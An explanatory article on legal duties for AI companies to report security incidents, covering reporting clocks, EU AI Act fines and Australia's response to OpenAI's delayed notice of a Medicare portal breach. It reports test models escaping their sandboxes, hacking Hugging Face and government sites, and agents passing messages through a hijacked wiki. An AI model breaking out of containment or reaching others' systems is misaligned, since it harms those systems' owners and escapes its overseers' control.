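# Sanctions for AI companies that report security incidents to governments late

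## What companies must report, to whom and by when

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority about a harmful or dangerous event within a fixed time. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers have long had such duties, but they are new for AI developers. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California's mandate took effect in January 2026. The US Congress had not passed one as of September 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

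A government can respond to a missed reporting deadline with anything from a minister's complaint to a criminal case. Its options depend on what the company had to report, and much of the argument over AI incidents in 2026 was about that more than the size of any fine. A *security incident* here means either a breach of a company's own systems or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), or unauthorised access by the company's model to someone else's systems.

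### The five elements of a reporting duty

Wei and Heim identify seven dimensions in the design of reporting systems, including the policy goal, the kind of incident and the reporter's anonymity. For sanctions, five elements are enough: who must report, which events count, when the clock starts, who receives the report, and what happens if the report is late. A company that disputes a penalty can contest any of these.

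Each reporting duty applies to a defined class of organisation, and a company outside that class need not report under it, however serious the incident. California's SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable general models. It sets its thresholds by computing power and, for some obligations, revenue. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, its category for the most capable models. Older laws on hacking cover much more of the economy. *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study by the US Department of Homeland Security that found 45 separate federal reporting requirements. Twenty-two agencies administer these requirements, which cover pipelines, hospitals, banks and telephone companies, among others.

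The events that companies must report also vary. The AI Act covers *serious incidents*, which Article 3(49) defines by the harm that results, and SB 53 covers *critical safety incidents*. China's 2023 rules on generative AI instead require providers to report illegal content. The threshold in US federal cyber rules ranges from "substantial loss" to "disruption", and some of these rules require a report when harm is only possible.

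A reporting threshold based on harm leaves out strange events that hurt nobody. For two months, OpenAI's agents (programs that use a model to do tasks largely on their own) occupied a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that the agents had stolen nothing and done no measurable harm, so no reporting deadline clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission anyway, though nobody has explained under which obligation.

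In the EU, companies must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. In California, they must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Telling the police, the press or the victim does not count as reporting to the office the law designates.

It also matters whether the recipient can punish the company. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting for learning, which aims to prevent future accidents, from reporting for accountability, which aims to hold somebody responsible. They observe that one system rarely serves both aims, because the prospect of a fine deters people from reporting. Some legislatures try to address this with a *limited-use protection*, which bars an authority from penalising a company on the basis of what it reported. The Commission offers a weaker protection. According to act legal's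 *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though whether this will hold in practice is not yet known.

A legislature may set a specific fine for late reporting, rely on a regulator's general powers, or provide no sanction, in which case the only pressure to report on time is political.

### When the clock starts

The *reporting clock* is the time allowed for a report, such as 72 hours or 15 days, counted from a legally defined moment. Whether a report is late often depends on that starting moment, which people tend to forget even when they remember the time limit.

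Suppose the law gives a hypothetical developer seven days to report an incident. On 1 March, one of its models gets into a haulage firm's server during testing. On 9 March, a monitoring tool raises an alert, and an engineer who reads it notes odd traffic to an outside address. On 12 March, the security team confirms that the model got into a third party's machine. On 16 March, the company's lawyers conclude that the event meets the statutory definition. The company sends its report on 18 March.

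| The clock runs from | Start | Deadline | The report of 18 March is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 1 March | 8 March | ten days late |
| Awareness | 9 March | 16 March | two days late |
| Discovery | 12 March | 19 March | on time, with a day to spare |
| Determination | 16 March | 23 March | on time, with five days to spare |

The company behaves identically in all four rows. The labels are less firm than they look, because statutes do not use "awareness" and "discovery" consistently. A court might also hold that a competent company would have discovered the intrusion on 9 March, when the engineer read the alert. The deadline counted from discovery would then have passed on 16 March too.

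A clock that runs from occurrence is simple, but it can expire before anybody at the company knows there is something to report. If the clock runs from determination, the company can delay its start by putting off the decision. US federal rules variously start the clock at discovery, reasonable belief or determination. The Homeland Security study recommended a basic limit of 72 hours from the moment a company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, as Simon and colleagues report. A short deadline can therefore allow more time than a long one. The US Department of Energy's limit is one hour, but the hour counts from a determination, which may come days after the reasonable belief that would start a 72-hour clock.

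Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems (those in sensitive uses such as hiring), the start of the reporting period also depends on what caused the incident. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the period starts once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has either established a causal link to its system or found one reasonably likely. A similar condition would matter a great deal for models that break into other people's systems, because an intrusion and its source may be discovered a week apart.

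SB 53 gives companies 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly mistakenly described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself.

### The breached organisation and the developer

Most reporting laws place a *duty on the breached organisation*, meaning that whoever suffered the break-in or lost the data must report it. This makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, since criminals won't report their own break-ins. Fewer laws place a *duty on the developer*, which requires the company whose model caused or contributed to the incident to report it.

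The difference mattered little in practice while models only answered questions. Once a model can break into a stranger's network by itself, the intruder belongs to an identifiable company, whose staff and logs may provide facts the victim cannot obtain. The victim can describe which of its machines the model reached and which data left, but only the developer can say which model it was, what task it had, and whether it entered other networks. If the law binds only the victim, a government may receive a prompt and accurate report of a break-in by an unknown intruder, while the company that could identify the intruder has no obligation to report.

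A company can also be both the breached organisation and the developer of the models responsible. OpenAI was both in July 2026, when its models took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and entered other firms' systems.

### The incidents of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls on their test environment and reached the public internet from 8 July, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without outside warning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company had reported the matter to law enforcement and did not know which model had powered the attack.

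On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI began investigating an internal alert on 19 July, but nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face. It found the connection and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). That was five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Sources quoted in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said the FBI had heard about the hack before OpenAI noticed its agent's part in it.

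It is less clear exactly when OpenAI informed governments. A spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an unnamed person who said the company had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. Rozen reported for Reuters that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that, according to European Commission officials, both companies informed them before the incidents became public. For OpenAI, that would mean 20 or 21 July.

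It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have known sooner. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, responders found that an internal service had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline and let the cybersecurity tests resume two days later. The Hugging Face intrusion had not happened yet, so none of these events could have started the reporting period for it. But the 5 July compromise was itself a security incident, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also writes that the significance of the agents' communications was not apparent at the time to the leaders in charge of incident response. A law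 that sets its deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident therefore has to specify whether the engineer on call must be aware of it or somebody with authority to act.

The reported scope of the incident also grew after the first announcement. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying the owners of affected services.

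OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents, out of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. On Monday 27 July Anthropic sent notice to all three organisations and to Irregular, the outside firm that had helped run the tests. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three, neither of which had noticed anything.

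These dates make a stronger case for a reporting duty on the developer than the Hugging Face dates do, because Hugging Face knew of its intruder, whereas the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. A duty on those organisations alone would have produced no report until Anthropic contacted them. If the deadline had been 15 days from the occurrence in April, it would have passed by mid-May, some ten weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew.

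Neither company was clearly required to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 broadly covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. According to TNW, the Act's duties apply once a company places a model on the market, but OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible. More cases came to light later in the year, including an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal.

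### Late, missing and false reports

A company that does owe a report can fail in three ways, which the law treats differently. The first is reporting late, which is usually easy to prove once the report arrives because the report contains the evidence. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, requires the report to give the incident's start and end dates. The public may still be unable to tell whether a report was late. When OpenAI reported the wiki episode, the Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when it had arrived.

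A company can also fail to report an incident at all. The authority then has no report whose date it can check, and must learn of the incident from a victim, an employee or an outsider. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the agents on the German wiki. A company that doesn't report may have missed the incident or may be concealing it, and an investigator needs its internal logs to tell which. Published procedures would help, but in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. If a law punishes a late report as heavily as a missing one, a company that has already missed its deadline has some reason to stay quiet and hope nobody discovers the incident.

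Finally, a company can report on time but get the contents wrong. Honest gaps are normally allowed. The EU's code accepts a first report with missing information if the company records that it is missing, then expects updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. However, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers can be fined solely for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading answers to a formal demand, so a company that can defend the timing of its report can still be penalized for what it wrote afterwards.

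Authorities seldom have to begin with a penalty. The AI Office has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. Taken across jurisdictions, the remedies run in roughly this order of severity, although an order to withdraw a successful model could cost a company more than most fines:

1. public criticism by ministers or parliaments, and informal talks with the company
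2. a *request for information*, a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers
3. an order to correct the problem, or to restrict or withdraw a model
4. a fine or other *civil penalty*, a sum that a regulator or court orders a company to pay without a criminal conviction
5. a lawsuit by an attorney general or a securities regulator
6. a *referral*, one authority's formal request that police or prosecutors consider a criminal case, and then prosecution

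## Pressure from ministers and parliaments

A government can criticise a company in public, call its chief executive or open an inquiry without first proving the company broke a law. When no reporting duty covers an incident, these may be the only tools it has. Australia used all three in 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a data portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

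### The breach of the Medicare portal

The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. While researching medical spending, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that publishes health statistics. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the site.

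The agent found that it could run commands on the server by sending them through the site's public reporting page, without an account or password. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the information the agent took as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

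Prime Minister Albanese said an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website in June. A law that requires reports only of serious harm would probably not have covered the breach. But Reuters described it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website (*Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, The Straits Times), and Australians are attached to Medicare.

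On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the chronology below from those documents. The last two entries come from an Associated Press report, KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*. Dates are Australian.

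| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the flaw is real | 87 |
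| 15 September | They confirm it | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

The email came 83 days after the breach on either country's calendar. The often-cited figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. Counted from discovery, the delay was 30 days if OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, or 29 if it did so on 12 August. The security team may have known slightly earlier, since it had written the incident down by 12 August.

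Some press reports misdate the breach. The Associated Press reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated it to 18 July, but Reuters quoted him the same day as saying June, and the tabled documents also give June. Counting from the July date gives a delay of 54 days, which understates OpenAI's delay by a month.

The two parts of the delay have different causes. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened this period, though a duty to monitor agents might have. For the remaining month, OpenAI knew but had not told the Australian government. Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said that the company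 had wanted to understand more of the facts first. A reporting deadline is meant to prevent this kind of wait.

### An email to a public mailbox

OpenAI emailed its notice to Services Australia's public address for reporting security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, but its staff checked this mailbox only once a day, so they found the message about 35 hours after it arrived.

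Staff then handled the email as they would any tip from the public, by checking whether the flaw existed. This was reasonable, but the procedure for tips was not designed for the more urgent news that an outside system had already used the flaw in June. Services Australia took four days to investigate and report the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a rewrite of press reports by the aggregator Head Topics. The prime minister's office learned of the matter nine days after the email.

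Albanese complained about how OpenAI notified the government, as well as when, and he had a point, because OpenAI already had contacts in Canberra. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for at least three weeks, although it is not clear whether Altman knew.

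But the government was mostly responsible for the nine-day delay after the email. Even if a law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours, an email to the wrong mailbox might have met the deadline and still left ministers uninformed for more than a week. A government that wants reports within hours has to name one office to receive them and staff it at weekends. The review that followed recommended clearer rules on how agencies pass such reports upwards.

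The tabled messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Because there was no agreed procedure for disclosure, OpenAI had a good deal of control over when the public learned that an Australian government website had been broken into.

### What the pressure obtained

Albanese and Altman spoke by telephone on 23 September in New York, where both were attending the United Nations General Assembly. Albanese then told reporters he had expressed "Australia's extreme concern" and that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also described the breach in his speech to the United Nations. OpenAI first said in a statement that its models "took actions we did not intend", then published an apology before the end of the month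 for both the breach and its handling of it.

The apology is the result most plausibly due to the call and the public rebuke. The technical briefing came a day or so before them, and OpenAI had offered one in its original email. Still, the briefing was the most useful thing the government got in September, because OpenAI had the best record of what had happened on the government's server. Gallagher said that officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI explained it.

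The government also set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. Albanese said the review would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had failed to detect the breach. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. In response to the review, the Department of Home Affairs has ordered a stocktake of systems across government by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews. No charges followed, and the federal police said in November that they had not opened an investigation.

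Parliament had appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026), three weeks before OpenAI's email. The committee's task was to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and whether existing law was adequate. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney on 6 October.

Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon instead. He began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He explained the month of silence and said the company had learned to notify people with partial information rather than wait. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. This was probably the most important exchange of the day. Services Australia, like the two organisations that Anthropic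 reached in July, had nothing to report until the developer wrote to it.

The committee learned other things that OpenAI might not have volunteered in one place. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* gives these details:

- OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public.
- The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.
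- It was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of records for further incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

Kwon also promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, extend its review of agents' tests back to November 2025, and monitor models more closely during training.

Australian pressure explains only part of OpenAI's response. OpenAI began searching its records after the Hugging Face intrusion, and that search uncovered the Medicare breach. It had also announced a new framework for investigating and disclosing such incidents the week before Albanese went public. More than 100 other organisations had reason to be annoyed with the company at the time. Australia itself seems to have obtained an apology, a senior witness, and a public commitment to notify early even when the facts are incomplete.

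That commitment is useful but has no legal force. If OpenAI waits another month next time, Australian ministers will have the same tools they had in September, and a second rebuke may attract less attention than the first. Reuters noted in September that OpenAI had repeatedly disclosed incidents well after they happened, sometimes because it discovered them late and sometimes because it had at first chosen not to disclose them.

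The hearing was also a weak way to check facts. A committee in Sydney has no practical way to force an executive who lives in California to attend, and it could not check what it heard against the companies' logs. When Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that Anthropic had found no cases involving Australian government websites, the committee had to rely on his statement. The documents that parliament obtained in November came from the government's side of the correspondence. They show when officials in Canberra learned of the breach and what they wrote to one another. They do not show who at OpenAI knew in August or who decided to wait, so the public has to rely on Kwon's explanation.

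Both companies told the committee that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The government could therefore complain that OpenAI had used this discretion badly, but not that it had missed a deadline.

### The Canadian comparison

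Canadian ministers had been in a similar position earlier in the year, over OpenAI's decision not to report a user to the police. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content and had considered telling the police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. After the shooting, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, summoned company representatives to Ottawa. OpenAI later promised to refer more cases and to set up a direct line to the Canadian police, and Altman apologised to the town.

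Summoning OpenAI produced much the same results in Ottawa as in Canberra: a meeting, an apology and a change in the company's own policy. The harm was far worse in Canada, but the reporting problem was also harder. OpenAI would have had to judge from a person's conversations whether that person was dangerous, and a rule that requires such judgements will send the police some private conversations of people who were never going to hurt anyone. In the Medicare case, OpenAI already had a record of its own agent entering someone else's server, and could have reported it without predicting anyone's behaviour or disclosing a customer's conversations. The Canadian case is therefore better evidence of what ministers can get from OpenAI than of what a duty to report security incidents should contain.

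### The proposed Australian regulator

Australia's government now wants to require companies to disclose incidents rapidly, rather than leave disclosure to their discretion. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. The proposal would also require companies to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, and allow independent evaluation of their models. The regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body that would supply technical expertise, and could impose "significant penalties" on companies that failed to comply.

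None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has promised further details of its national AI standards by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published them by early December. The timetable seems to have slipped. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which summarises ABC News reporting, says the government had earlier aimed to introduce its bill by the end of 2026.

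The announcements settle only some parts of the future reporting duty. The duty would bind developers, since ministers want it to apply to every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia. The security obligations would cover development as well as deployment, so the law could reach models that a company never releases. This matters because the agent in the Medicare portal was internal, and the EU's duties may not apply to a model that has not reached the market.

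The bill would require companies to report a broad range of events, including cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. This definition would cover an agent that enters a server without doing damage. Read literally, it would also cover a model that ignores an instruction during a routine test, so a company that runs billions of tests would have to file an enormous number of reports. The bill will need a narrower threshold, perhaps based on whether the model reached a system that belonged to someone else.

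Nobody has announced the length of the deadline. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that the review asked for mandatory, time-bound reporting and that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said he wanted reports to come "immediately". If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of the breach, the deadline would have passed on 22 June, about seven weeks before OpenAI is known to have recorded the incident. If the 72 hours had run from discovery, the deadline would have passed in mid-August, and OpenAI would have been almost four weeks late.

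The size of the penalties is also undecided. Australia's recent online safety law, the Digital Duty of Care, gives some idea of what parliament will accept. It allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* (2026). The fixed sum would be modest for a leading AI developer, since OpenAI's search of its records would cost about as much in five months. A percentage of turnover would be harder to absorb. The review also proposed looking at criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. The new rules are unlikely to affect the Medicare case, and Head Topics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for it.

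Parliament's committee has asked for many of the same things. It sent early recommendations to Albanese on 12 October and later published a final report with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The report calls for clear reporting deadlines and a limit on how regulators can use the information companies must disclose. It also proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. For companies that train their models abroad, the committee suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could do this work. The committee could not inspect OpenAI's records in October, but an evaluator with that access could have done so in August.

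Qualified staff may be hard to find. After the announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would test the models and investigate serious incidents, and how the government would know they were capable of doing so. Without qualified staff, a regulator would depend on companies to explain their own incidents, much as Gallagher's officials did in September.

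The plan has support across party lines. The opposition welcomed the new safeguards while warning against stifling innovation, and the committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair both signed the October letter. Britain is at an earlier stage. A House of Commons committee has asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a separate regulator, and lists the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Commons committee can only recommend a bill, and ministers decide whether to introduce one.

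### Data centres, public consent and Washington

Without a statute, pressure works only if the company wants something from the government or the public. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports, and AI companies have sought changes to copyright law so that they can train models in Australia. OpenAI's commercial interests there probably help to explain why a senior executive flew in to apologise over a breach that exposed no personal data.

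Public opinion gives the government more leverage. In a JWS Research survey from August, before anyone outside OpenAI had reason to know of the breach, 44 percent of Australians viewed AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. Ministers often talk about "social licence", the informal public acceptance that a business needs to operate without constant opposition. Anthony Albanese has said that AI companies will lack community support without it. In a statement he published in July, his government had already spoken of making that licence "enforceable".

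Australia could use planning approvals to press AI companies to report incidents promptly. The parliamentary committee recommends licensing large data centres and giving the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new models trained in Australia. A company that needs a licence has a continuing reason to stay on good terms with the authority that grants it. But refusing a data centre because of one late email would be disproportionate, and OpenAI could build elsewhere. The threat would also have no effect on a developer with no plans to build in Australia, even if its agents entered just as many Australian websites.

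The government also wants the investment. The Office of AI, which it set up in July to write the new standards, is also meant to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Ministers present the two aims as compatible. They believe that training in Australia would give the authorities more "access and influence" with the leading companies, Information Age reports, and Marles described engagement with the companies as central to the review's recommendations. They may be right, since officials could inspect a facility near Sydney more easily than one in Texas. But ministers also have a reason to be lenient with a company whose investment they are trying to win. So far they have refused some of the industry's requests, rejecting the copyright exemptions that OpenAI and Anthropic sought and telling the companies to negotiate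 licences with rights holders instead.

Pressure from the United States is a further constraint, because most of the companies that a frontier AI law would cover are American. Washington warned that Australia's Digital Duty of Care would lead to censorship of lawful speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Australia Set to Pass Digital Duty of Care* (2026), and the American ambassador, David Brat, said that it would disproportionately affect American companies. The censorship objection would be hard to repeat against a duty to report break-ins, which has nothing to do with speech, but the objection about American companies would apply with even more force to a law aimed at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Australian parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care despite both objections, with the 5 percent maximum intact.

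## Fines under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models for failing to report a serious incident, among other grounds. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026 and has not yet fined anybody. Its first inquiries concern hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The hacks took place before the power took effect, during tests, and injured nobody, and the companies could use any of these facts in their defence.

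### The duty and the Code's deadlines

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It also requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from development, and to protect their models from cyberattack. A company that reports an incident promptly can still breach these other obligations.

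"Without undue delay" does not specify a number of days. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supply the numbers for companies that sign the Code:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
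| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after it learns of the breach. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have ended on 25 July, four days after the company's public disclosure. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July, so its five days would have ended on 29 July, the day before it published. Commission officials have said only that Anthropic told them before publication. If it told them on the morning of 30 July, it was a day late under the Code, assuming that the five-day limit applied.

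The company files updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then files a final report within 60 days. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A company that keeps finding new victims could therefore file updates for a long time, although the Code lets it combine similar incidents in one report.

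OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, but signing is voluntary. A signatory that reports a serious cybersecurity breach on the eighth day has broken its commitment under the Code, but the Commission could fine it for lateness only by showing that the delay was "undue" under Article 55. The Code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so meeting the Code's deadline does not rule out a fine.

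The obligation to "keep track of" incidents could matter as much as the deadlines. A deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have started during the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. But a company whose records are too poor to reveal an incident may already be violating Article 55. The Code's preamble explains that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of an incident, so the company needs a system for recording it beforehand.

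### Hacks that injure nobody

All of this applies only to a serious incident. Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full, defines one by its consequences. An incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, counts as serious if it causes any of these harms, even indirectly:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
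- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Unauthorised access to a computer is not on the list. A hack that injures nobody qualifies only if it causes one of the other listed harms, which the draft guidance defines narrowly. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, essential records cannot be reliably restored or a power substation would take years to replace. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, but only if the damage exceeds 5 percent of the purchase price. A hack of a server that engineers can wipe and reinstall over a weekend would probably meet neither test.

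The Commission has a better argument based on fundamental rights. The EU's Charter protects personal data, so a model that copies customer records might infringe obligations that protect a fundamental right. But the draft guidance would limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes applicants by ethnicity. An agent that reads a few files on one company's server falls far below that threshold.

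The guidance concerns high-risk systems and expressly does not cover Article 55, so the AI Office could read the definition of a serious incident more broadly for frontier developers. One reason the guidance gives for its narrow reading is to spare authorities too many unimportant reports, which is less of a concern when only a few companies develop the most capable models. But the Act has only one definition, and a court would want a reason for interpreting it in two ways.

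The Code complicates matters by setting a separate five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. A signatory could reply that, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation of the Code, so the five-day deadline applies only to a breach that also causes one of the harms in Article 3(49). The deadline would still have an effect, because a signatory would have five days instead of 15 to report a cyberattack that seriously damages property. The AI Office could answer that the Code says it should be interpreted in light of its purpose, with a focus on systemic risk, and that its drafters would be unlikely to have singled out the theft of model weights if it became reportable only after someone had misused them.

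The company's reading seems closer to the text, although Hannes Bastians and Herbosch concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable. Many harmless hacks would also fit the Code's definition of a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess risks, but the reporting deadlines do not cover them. If an agent got into a European health portal and took nothing of value, as happened in Australia, its developer could plausibly record a near miss without telling anyone.

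Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. Providers normally have 15 days from becoming aware of an incident, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several member states. Companies do not have to file these reports yet because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

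### From a request for information to a decision

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. It also needs a way to learn of incidents that companies do not report. It has a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and a complaints channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

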